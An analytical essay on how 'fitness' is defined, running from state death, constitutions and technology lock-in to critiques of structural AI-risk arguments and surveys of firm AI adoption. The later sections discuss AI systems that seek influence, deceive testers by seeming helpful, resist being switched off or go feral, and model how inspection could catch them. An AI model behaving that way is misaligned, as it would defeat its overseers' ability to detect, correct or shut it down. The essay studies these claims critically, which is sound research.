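Tanisha Fazal studied the survival of individual states in *State Death* (2007). About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so a revolution or a change of name doesn't count. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were among the most likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory first, so it has a reason to act even if it would rather leave the buffer alone. A well-governed country could therefore die because of its location.

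Violent state deaths have been rare since 1945. Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States has backed with its power. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. States have continued to disappear in other ways, as East Germany did in 1990 when it joined West Germany.

This norm weakens the connection between a state's strength and its survival. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for years no authority governed the whole country, yet Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations. Somaliland, in the north, declared independence the same year and built a working government, but no UN member recognized it for more than thirty years. Somalia was fitter throughout if fitness means survival as a recognized state, but Somaliland was fitter if it means the ability to collect taxes and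 keep order.

Fazal's finding is consistent with Spruyt's account. Mutual recognition first helped the sovereign state displace its rivals, and later protected states that lacked the abilities Spruyt credits for part of that success. The environment changed, much as it does for a firm that receives a subsidy, and the protection could end if powerful states stopped enforcing the norm. Anyone who argues, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe does, that military and economic competition steers how societies develop has to explain what penalty a weak state now faces.

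Whole-state survival is also a coarse measure of conquest. Dan Altman's 2020 paper *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* showed that attempts to seize small pieces of territory continued after attempts to conquer entire states had become rare. A country that loses a province gets the same survival score as one that loses nothing. Measuring territory, population or income would distinguish them, but each measure would produce a different ranking.

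### Constitutions that last and constitutions that travel

Constitutions have clearer start dates than most institutions, which makes their lifespans easier to study. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton assembled records of national constitutions since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and estimated that half are replaced by age 19. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution would have about a 3.6% chance of being replaced each year.

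*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, if more groups took part in writing them, and if they are more detailed. The evidence that these features cause constitutions to last is weaker, because a country whose politicians are willing to consult widely may also be less likely to have a coup.

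To count deaths, Elkins and his colleagues had to distinguish a new constitution from an amended one. They treated a revision as an amendment if the people making it claimed to follow the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they didn't. This rule is clear, but it can count a constitution as surviving after most of its contents have changed. Hungary adopted a communist constitution in 1949. In 1989, its parliament rewrote nearly every provision to create a multiparty democracy, but did so by amendment. Under the rule, the constitution therefore lasted more than sixty years, until 2012, although most of its original provisions lasted only forty.

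How long an institution lasts isn't a good guide to its influence either. A Spanish assembly wrote the Constitution of Cádiz in 1812, while French troops occupied much of the country. It limited the king's powers and made the nation sovereign. King Ferdinand VII abolished it in 1814. Liberals restored it from 1820 to 1823 and again from 1836 to 1837, so it was in force for about six and a half years altogether, a third of a constitution's typical lifespan.

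Spain's constitution of 1812 was short-lived, but it spread widely. Revolutionaries in Naples made their king accept it in 1820, and rebels in Piedmont obtained it the following year. Portugal's constitution of 1822 drew heavily on it, as did several of the first constitutions in Latin America, including Mexico's of 1824. Most of the European copies were short-lived too. Austrian troops ended the Neapolitan version within a year, and the Piedmontese version lasted only weeks.

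The Cádiz constitution was therefore unfit if fitness means survival, but very fit if it means being copied. Neither measure shows how well it worked as a system of government. Liberals had little chance to see it in operation, and many probably copied it for legitimacy, because it was a well-known symbol of resistance to absolute monarchy. By the copying measure, an institution can also lose fitness without changing. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, but David Law and Mila Versteeg argued in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (2012) that other countries' constitutions had been growing less like it.

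### How one technology replaces another

For technologies, the usual measure is market share. John Fisher and Robert Pry, who worked at General Electric, published an influential method of forecasting it in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They proposed that a new technology replaces an old one at a rate proportional to how much of the old one is left. With s for the new technology's share and k for a constant, their model is:

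ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

This is the replicator equation for two types, with k standing for the difference between their growth rates. Dividing the new technology's share by the old one's gives a ratio, s/(1 − s), whose logarithm rises by k every year. Two readings of the share are therefore enough to estimate k. If the share goes from 10% to 50% in ten years, the ratio goes from 1/9 to 1, and:

k = ln(9) / 10 ≈ 0.22 a year

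Over the next ten years the ratio grows ninefold again, from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the model predicts a share of 90%. After another ten years the ratio is 81 to 1, a share of 98.8%. The curve is S-shaped because the new technology has few users at the beginning and few left to gain at the end.

Fisher and Pry compared the model with 17 replacements, such as synthetic fibres for natural ones, margarine for butter and detergent for soap. When they adjusted for the different speeds, the cases lay close to a single curve. They concluded that once a replacement had reached a few per cent of the market, it would probably go to completion. But their cases had all already made headway, so the sample has the same flaw as a study of only surviving firms, and it provides little evidence about new products that reached 3% and then failed.

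Forecasts from early data are also sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose a product's measured share goes from 2% to 4% in two years. The model predicts that it will reach 90% about 15 years later. If the second reading should have been 3.5%, the model predicts about 19 years instead.

An S-shaped curve doesn't explain why the new technology wins. The number k describes how quickly the shares changed, so saying that margarine spread because its k was high would be circular. An explanation has to connect k with something like price, taste or a wartime shortage of butter, and k will change when these do. In the 1970s, Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended the method to the world's energy supply and found that the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas had followed smooth curves for more than a century. They projected that coal's share would keep falling, but it then stopped falling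 for decades and was still more than a quarter of the world's commercial energy in the 2010s.

### When users attract more users

The assumption that k is constant fails most seriously if people prefer whatever others are already using. A telephone is more useful when more people can answer it, and a popular type of machine is easier to repair. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The simplest way to add it to the equation is to replace k with c(s − s*), where c is a positive number and s* is the share at which the two technologies are equally attractive.

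If c = 0.5 and s* = 30%, a new technology with 10% of the market grows 10 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, so its share falls towards zero. With 50% it grows 10 points faster, and with 90% it grows 30 points faster. Which technology is fitter therefore depends on their market shares. The personal reward for following a norm in the village model has the same form, with x̃ in place of s*, so the same mathematics describes a drinking custom and a telephone network.

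W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how chance can decide which technology crosses the threshold. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive one at a time in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both value a technology more when it has more users.

For example, suppose each buyer values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 10 and the other at 8, and each previous buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first, everyone buys their favourite. If A gets more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead outweighs the 2 points by which B's supporters prefer B, so everyone buys A from then on and the market is locked in.

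If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, A's lead behaves like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. It is certain to cross one of the two thresholds eventually, after 441 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. An observer who knew everything about both technologies couldn't predict the winner. Reversing the result becomes more expensive over time. When A is 30 ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 persuades the next supporter of B to buy B, but when A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 8.

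The technology that wins the market can be worse for everyone in the long run. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. With more than thirty users, B would be the better technology, but the first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. Each buyer chooses sensibly, and no one would gain by being the first to try B.

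In Arthur's basic model, nobody owns a technology or tries to promote it. An owner confident in B could give it away to the first thirty users and charge later ones more. The model also assumes that the benefits of popularity keep growing. If they level off early, both technologies may survive, each with the users who naturally prefer it.

### The keyboard dispute

The economist Paul David had already given a famous example of lock-in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The standard English keyboard layout, QWERTY, is named after the first six letters on its top row and dates from typewriters of the 1870s, whose metal type bars tended to jam. Typists learned the layout to be employable, and employers bought machines that the available typists could use, so each group's choice gave the other more reason to choose the same layout.

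In 1936, August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival keyboard layout designed for speed. David reported that the US Navy had tested it in the 1940s and found that the cost of retraining typists would be recovered within ten days of full-time work. Yet hardly anyone switched, and on his account the standard layout remained dominant because of events in the nineteenth century, even though jamming bars had long ceased to be a problem.

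Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly designed and noted that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time with a financial interest in the result, seems to have been involved in it. A 1956 government study reached a different conclusion. Typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and extra practice on the standard keyboard then produced better results than further practice on Dvorak. Studies of hand movements suggested that Dvorak's advantage was small at most. Liebowitz and Margolis added that many early typewriter makers had competed with different designs, so the standard layout had won against real alternatives.

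This is strong evidence against the claim that typists are stuck with a much worse keyboard. It doesn't show that the standard layout is the best possible one, since another layout could be slightly better, but not by enough to justify retraining. It also doesn't refute Arthur's model, in which either the better or the worse technology can win. Both sides of the dispute agreed that nearly everyone used the standard keyboard, so counting users couldn't settle whether its success reflected its quality. They had to measure how fast people typed.

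Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished outcomes that look regrettable in hindsight from mistakes that someone could have avoided at the time. If nobody in 1880 could have known that a faster keyboard layout was possible, choosing the existing one wasn't an error. What people know at the time is part of the environment that determines a technology's fitness.

### Technologies in use

The historian David Edgerton objects in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and their first appearance, although most people at any time depend on much older things. Judging technologies by their use gives a different account of which ones matter. For example, the car is the usual symbol of twentieth-century transport, but by 2000 factories were making more than twice as many bicycles as cars each year.

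His distinction also affects how to read a substitution curve. Analysts generally apply Fisher and Pry's method to annual purchases or consumption. For margarine, these are nearly the same as the amount in use, but machines last longer. Suppose the technology in the earlier example is a machine that always lasts 15 years, and that total sales are the same every year.

| Year | New design's share of sales | New design's share of machines in use |
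|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 90% | 61% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 92% |

In year 10, the two designs sell equally well, but the factories contain four old machines for every new one. Sales figures are more useful to a manufacturer planning production, while the count of installed machines is more useful to a government estimating how much fuel they burn.

Shares also leave out absolute growth, as they did with film cameras. Oil's share of the world's energy supply grew for much of the twentieth century, but the world burned far more coal at the end of that century than at the beginning. New technologies can even increase demand for old ones. Railways brought more goods to town, and horses had to carry them from the station. In 1941, when tanks had been in use for 25 years, the German army took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union.

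## Which measure of fitness do arguments about structural AI risk assume?

Whether railways beat horses depends on whether we measure the horses' share of transport or the amount of work they did. Writers on structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice of measure when they argue that people, firms and governments that hold back on AI will lose to those that don't. Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and competition surrounding AI, rather than from one malicious user or one faulty system.

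Most arguments about structural AI risk rely on selection. According to these arguments, competition will favour certain states, firms or AI systems, and the winners will serve people badly. Few include a definition of winning. To find the measure of fitness that an argument assumes, we can identify what competes, in what population and for what kind of success, and then look for the step that would fail if success meant something else.

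### States and companies that fall behind

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which is about technology as a whole, argues that military and economic competition steers societies. The competitors are whole societies, and their fitness is their military and economic strength relative to their rivals.

Strength can affect the outcome in two ways. Rivals may conquer a society that refuses a powerful technology, or its rulers may adopt the technology to avoid being conquered. Conquest has seldom eliminated weak countries since 1945, so for today's governments the argument depends mainly on rulers adopting the technology out of fear. Fear can be enough, but only while rulers believe that falling behind is dangerous, so a treaty that reassured them would weaken the argument.

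Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar claim in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how people might gradually lose control of society to AI. He writes that some states may try to slow AI down but will quickly fall behind "economically and militarily". The measure of fitness is relative growth, so a state could get richer every year and still fall behind.

Andrew Critch applies the idea to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. In one, companies buy software that advises managers, then let it manage the staff, and later replace the staff as well. Automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each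 company tries, roughly speaking, to produce as much as possible, and together they use up resources that people need to live.

In Critch's story, the competition is between ways of running a company, which succeed by producing more. Old-fashioned companies don't have to close, but automated companies do have to become large in absolute terms, because having 99% of a tiny market wouldn't be enough for an industry to exhaust a country's water. A reader of the post objected that a company that faithfully served its shareholders could also automate, join the web and produce just as efficiently, so competition to produce wouldn't eliminate it. The story therefore depends on a further premise, that looking after people's interests reduces output. This is plausible for pollution, where the company saves money and others bear the harm, but it isn't obviously true of everything a company does.

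### Policies that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems themselves. Developers train a system by trying an enormous number of "policies", or ways of responding to situations, and keeping those that score well. Some of these policies might aim to gain influence. They would score well too, because a system has no influence until developers release it, and they won't release one that scores badly. After release, such systems could use their positions to gain more influence, until people could neither do without them nor remove them.

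Both the population and the measure of fitness change partway through this argument. During training, policies compete for a high score. After release, systems compete for influence. Christiano claims only that influence-seeking policies can score as well in training as honestly helpful ones, not that they score better. If they do score as well, both kinds have the same relative fitness, and training favours neither. The number of influence-seekers that survive training then depends on how common they were among the policies tried. Christiano fears that they are common, since many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, but he says he doesn't know how often they will turn up.

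### From copies to influence

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies much more openly on evolutionary theory. He argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions, because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more than others. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a creature's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

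He defines an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation", which we could measure by counting running copies. But his examples imply other measures. He says that products in greater demand propagate further and faster, which makes sales the measure. When competitors imitate TikTok's short videos, a feature spreads, and TikTok gains nothing from its spread. An AI that its operators find hard to switch off is fitter because that installation lasts longer. Companies and countries that hand work over to AI "expand their influence", and his conclusion is about influential AIs rather than numerous ones.

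His own account of web browsers shows that one of these measures can fall while another does not. Google's Chrome took users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built a new browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome. Someone who now switches from Chrome to Edge lowers Chrome's share of users without reducing the number of copies of that technology.

A system's number of copies and its influence can differ even more. Suppose ten million people have a free recipe assistant on their phones, while a single copy of another system decides which companies a large bank will lend to. The lending system has far more influence. Even if it got its position by deceiving the bank, that wouldn't show that deceptive systems are the most widely copied.

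Hendrycks therefore needs a premise that connects propagation with power. He gives reasons to expect that competition will push firms to let AIs spend money, control other AIs, and hire and fire staff. These reasons are plausible, but they concern what firms delegate to AIs, and they would apply equally if every AI were identical and there were no selection among them.

The comparison in Hendrycks's title involves another bearer of fitness, the way a task is done. He treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. When software takes over an accountant's work, human labour becomes a rarer way of keeping accounts, but the accountant is still alive and may have as many children as before.

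### What "displaced" means

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces these contributions, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The argument doesn't require AIs to be selfish. The paper predicts that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to use AI in place of people, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

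A displaced firm might be bankrupt, or it might still be trading with a smaller market share or less influence over laws and customs. The chapters that follow don't settle which, because each uses its own measure. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage and may become uncompetitive, which suggests that they close but doesn't state it. Ideas and practices compete by their ability to "replicate and persist", which combines copying with survival. States adopt AI to maintain their power relative to other states, so the measure for them is relative power.

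Even within culture, the two halves of that measure can give different results. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed an emotional, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later AIs. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting, although suppliers usually adjust their products to prevent this. Sydney is therefore fit by the number of models that can produce it, but unfit by the number of conversations in which customers meet it.

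The chapter on culture also relies on the failure of whole communities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that extremely harmful customs used to disappear because the communities that followed them lost out to others. AIs could remove this safeguard by spreading customs that no longer depend on people. But at the rates recorded for New Guinea clans, group failure takes centuries to make a custom common or rare. A safeguard that slow can't have protected people much within their lifetimes, so its loss may matter less than the chapter suggests.

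Their distinction between two kinds of disempowerment is more helpful. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%, and that people's spending grows by 2% a year and the AIs' by 10%. After fifty years, people spend 2.7 times as much as at the start but direct only 30% of the total. This can happen without any firm closing. Absolute disempowerment requires something more, such as AI systems bidding up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food.

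### Recent arguments that name their measures

Unusually, Harré (2025) defines fitness explicitly in *From Firms to Computation*, as a group's ability to persist, grow and expand its influence. For AI systems inside an organization, his measures include how often staff use them, how much computing power they receive and how often developers update them. He treats performance, such as accuracy or speed, as separate from fitness, which leaves open whether better-performing systems spread. He notes that the covariance between the two can be negative, for example when an organization restricts a powerful system over safety concerns.

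Researchers still have to choose from such a list. A small translation program might handle a million requests a day on one computer, while a research system handles a hundred on a thousand computers. The translation program is fitter by use and the research system by computing power. Separately, the terms in Harré's version of the Price equation may not add up to the change in average performance. The ordinary equation pairs each member's fitness only with that member's own trait. Harré adds terms that pair people's fitness with the performance of the AIs they work with, and the AIs' fitness with the performance of the people, so his version is no longer an identity.

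*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of selection among AIs. In "breeder" scenarios, people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without such control. Success there means persisting and spreading, according to an article in the South African publication Stuff. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN says the study suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may soon meet every condition for Darwinian evolution.

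| Argument | What competes | Population | Measure of success | Step that depends on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Societies | Rival societies over the long run | Relative military and economic strength | Societies that refuse a powerful technology lose to rivals or give in |
| Christiano, on states | States | Other states | Relative economic and military growth | States that slow AI down can't change the general direction |
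| Christiano, on AI systems | Policies, then released systems | Policies tried in training, then systems in use | Training score, then influence | Influence-seekers pass training and later take control |
| Critch | Ways of running a company | Companies | Output | Automated companies come to control vital resources |
| Hendrycks | AI systems, products, features and the firms that use AI | AIs, and sometimes AIs and people together | Propagation, then sales, lasting use and influence | Traits that help an AI spread also give it power |
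| Kulveit and colleagues, on the economy | Firms | Rival firms | Competitiveness, not defined further | Firms that keep people in charge are "displaced" |
| Kulveit and colleagues, on culture | Ideas and practices | Other ideas and practices | Copying and persistence | Culture spreads without benefiting people |
| Kulveit and colleagues, on states | States | Other states | Relative power | States hand work over to AI and need citizens less |
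| Harré | Groups, people and AI systems | Organizations and their members | Persistence, growth and influence; for AIs, use and resources | Rules that help an organization succeed become common |
| Müller and colleagues, on ecosystems | AI systems that evolve | AIs in an open environment | Persistence and spread | AIs evolve without human control |

### Traits, mechanisms and new cases

To avoid circularity, a selection claim needs a mechanism, predictions for other cases, and a trait named independently of how widely it has spread. Hendrycks mostly names his traits this way. A tester can find out whether an AI deceives people, or breaks the law when it expects to get away with it, without knowing how many copies of it are running.

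Self-preservation is the exception. Hendrycks writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition", but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two medical programs each start with 100 hospitals as customers. The first is hard to remove, so it loses only 5% of its customers a year, and it gains 10%. The second is easy to switch off, so it loses 20%, but hospitals are more willing to try it, so it gains 35%. After five years, about 77 of the first program's original customers still use it, compared with 33 of the second's, but the first has 128 customers in total and the second has 201. The first program is fitter if we measure how long an installation lasts, but less fit if we measure propagation, as Hendrycks does.

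Hendrycks does give a mechanism for weak constraints. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent and some extra ones. This should make it more profitable, at least until it is caught. For example, a firm with a law-abiding agent might earn $10 million a year, while a firm with a looser agent earns $12 million but has a 5% chance at the end of each year of a penalty that closes it. Over five years the firm with the looser agent earns more on average, $54.3 million against $50 million. Over ten years it earns less, $96.3 million against $100 million, and only 60% of the firms that started with the looser agent are still open. The looser agent could still spread, because a harmful practice spreads whenever new firms adopt it faster than it closes the firms using it. So Hendrycks may be right that loosely constrained agents will have more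 copies, but this doesn't follow just from the fact that they have more options.

His mechanism for deception is more convincing. Developers reward an AI for answers that people judge to be true, so when people are mistaken, the AI is rewarded for agreeing with them. Buyers may similarly choose a system that only seems useful. This explains how flattery and persuasive errors could spread, but it gives less support to the claim that AIs will deceive people to gain power.

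Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition has already favoured less safe systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learn from huge amounts of text and acquire abilities their developers didn't expect. Hendrycks concludes that the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties. But he gives no counts of copies or sales, and the history is mainly about transparency, not deception or lawbreaking. It also doesn't show that being hard to understand helped the later systems, because the methods that improved their performance also made them opaque.

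Kulveit and colleagues can also identify their trait independently, since they propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The mechanism they propose is that AI can work without rest, is cheap to copy and may come to make better decisions than people. They don't compare the results of firms that keep people in charge with those of firms that don't, so their prediction still needs testing.

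The trait in Christiano's argument, seeking influence, is hard to observe. The claim isn't circular, because a system can seek influence and fail to get it, just as corrupt officials sometimes get caught. But an influence-seeking system may behave just like a helpful one during training, so evidence of its aim would have to come from elsewhere, such as its internal workings. Inferring the aim from the system's later influence would make the argument circular.

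### Who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as the evolution of wolves. Many dogs are gentle and obedient because breeders kill aggressive ones or stop them from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a broad meaning of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

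Developers decide which AIs to build and release, and customers decide which to buy. If they want obedient systems, selfishness makes an AI less fit. Boudry and Friederich call an AI "domesticated" as long as people control its reproduction. They add that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army might select the deadliest AI.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that fierce competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and an attack or accident can help ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aircraft do and that engineers understand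 it less well, but they don't think either difference would by itself favour selfish systems.

The airline example has a weakness they don't discuss. Passengers are both the customers and the people at risk, whereas a bank that buys a ruthless trading agent may profit while others bear the losses. If buyers select AIs the way breeders select animals, AIs will evolve to suit buyers, which may be bad for everyone else. Hendrycks's argument about weak constraints survives as a claim about what firms will want, not about what blind selection produces.

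Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AIs that resist being switched off if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for money and computing time. Boudry repeats in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Propagation is the natural measure of fitness for feral systems because no buyer or manager decides which of them continue.

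### Breeders judge by appearances

Selecting AI systems is least like breeding animals when the AI understands what it is being selected for. A puppy doesn't know why its owner is keeping it, but an advanced AI might know exactly what its testers are looking for. Christiano points out that if people give influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that a Darwinian account requires selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that breeding creates selfishness from nothing, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose argument requires only that a few influence-seeking policies turn up in training, after which testers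 may fail to remove them. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside the main reason to expect such policies: almost any goal gives a system some reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

A model is needed to work out how much protection breeding offers, and the economist Tyler Cowen asked for one in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He couldn't see why Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments, when biology and economics are full of models. He wanted the model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and he doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants. Second, people can offer an AI a contract that rewards it for results, as a shop pays its sales staff commission. In theory, an AI that doesn't mind risk would then do exactly what its employer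 wants.

The contract helps only if the AI wants the reward and the employer can measure the right result. Pleasing people has a similar limit because an AI might only appear useful, as Hendrycks had already warned. A small model with invented numbers can combine this warning with Cowen's point about pleasing people. Suppose 10% of systems seek influence and the rest are honestly helpful. In each round, every system takes a test, and developers copy the ones that pass until there are as many systems as before. Helpful systems pass 60% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes or give unwelcome answers. Influence-seekers pass 95% of the time, because they tell the testers what they want to hear. After five rounds, about 53% of the systems seek influence.

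Now suppose that inspectors examine the systems that pass and delete a fraction d of the influence-seekers. The relative success of the two kinds in each round is:

influence-seekers ÷ helpful systems = 0.95 × (1 − d) / 0.60

The share of influence-seekers falls if this ratio is below 1, which requires inspectors to catch more than 37% of them. If inspectors catch half, the share falls from 10% to about 3% after five rounds. Breeding therefore works in this model if inspectors can detect the trait without relying on the test, but makes the problem worse if they can't.

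Even in the successful case, the result depends on whether fitness is measured by share of systems or share of decisions. The remaining influence-seekers are 3% of systems, but if each controls ten times as many decisions as a helpful system does, together they control about a quarter of all decisions.

### What has to happen to those who hold back

If a government guaranteed the survival of every company that keeps people in charge, any argument that depends on such companies closing would fail. But several of the arguments depend only on a difference in growth. In the example of relative disempowerment, people's share of spending fell to 30% although nobody went out of business. Christiano's claim about states that slow AI down also requires only that other states grow faster. Critch's automated companies have to outgrow the rest and reach a large absolute size, but the rest can stay open.

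When rivals can't persuade or frighten those who abstain into changing, it matters more whether the abstainers disappear, and Dafoe's argument then depends on conquest. Kulveit and colleagues need something similar if by "displaced" they mean that resistance ends, because a company that survives with 5% of the market can still show customers an alternative and lobby for stricter laws. Their account of how harmful customs used to die out also depends on communities failing, or at least losing members to others.

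Hendrycks's argument about selfish traits requires only that traits be copied, as does the ecosystem scenario that Müller and colleagues describe. A deceptive program could spread to every firm in an industry without any firm closing. If the government extended its guarantee to all firms, the program might spread even faster, because firms it would have ruined would stay open and keep using it.

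## Do firms that hold back on AI lose out, and by which measure?

Nearly all arguments about structural AI risk rest on the assumption that holding back on AI puts a firm at a disadvantage, whichever measure of fitness is used. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, states a common version of this assumption, that firms adopting AI are more likely to survive and prosper. A firm can do one without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

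### How far AI has spread

The best running count of AI use by firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Bureau's data, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Willison averaged the six latest surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 23.3% for those with one to four.

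It's hard to follow the trend back any further because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function, and on 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead. Widening the question raises the figure a lot. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, a review of 44 studies of AI in firms, cites a comparison in which the narrow question gave 7% and the broad one 17%. The figure also depends on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when it weighted firms by employment.

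All these figures measure how widely firms have adopted a practice, which is fitness in the sense of being copied. They don't show that firms without AI are losing out. Closures can't explain the rise. If no existing firm had started or stopped using AI and no new firms had opened, about 36% of the non-users would have had to close within eleven months to bring the users' share from 17.3% to 24.6%. New firms could account for the rise only if they added almost a tenth to the number of firms and all of them used AI. Most of the rise must therefore come from existing firms adopting AI.

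### Why flat earnings settle little

Firms can copy a practice that does nothing for them, so adoption needs to be compared with earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share whose company was using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organization's operating earnings stayed at 37%. Only about 6% called the impact significant and put it at 5% of earnings or more.

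*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less effect. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

Individuals are much more enthusiastic, and 80% of the McKinsey respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but people can be wrong about this. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved since then, so the 19% is probably out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of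 their own speed is still a reason to prefer company accounts to workers' impressions.

A real gain in one person's work may also never show up in the firm's accounts. About a fifth of the McKinsey respondents reported that AI's running costs had limited how much they used it. Competition may also force firms to pass the benefit on to customers. Castellacci describes firms that buy the same customer-facing system as their rivals to avoid falling behind, so none of them gains an advantage.

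This possibility makes the flat earnings figure much less informative than it looks. In the earlier example of two shops, a survey of the shopkeepers would have found no gain from late opening, yet a shop that refused to open late would still have lost income. Finding out what non-users lose requires comparing them with users, because the change in users' earnings since last year doesn't measure that loss.

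### Users and non-users compared

Simple comparisons favour firms that use AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which 68% of small businesses that used AI frequently increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of those that used it rarely or never. Texas Border Business's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarizes a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which firms that used AI were at least seven percentage points more likely to report growth in sales, profit and staff.

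Neither result shows that AI helped, as PYMNTS points out. Suppose strong firms have an 80% chance of growing in a given year and weak ones have a 30% chance, whether or not they use AI. If 76% of frequent users are strong firms but only 14% of non-users are, then 68% of frequent users and 37% of non-users will grow, the same figures as in the survey.

Stronger firms probably do adopt AI first. Yotzov and colleagues found more use of AI at younger and more productive firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, if they had more accumulated research spending and more software per employee. When the analysis left out technology companies and those that do a lot of research, only the link with research spending remained statistically clear.

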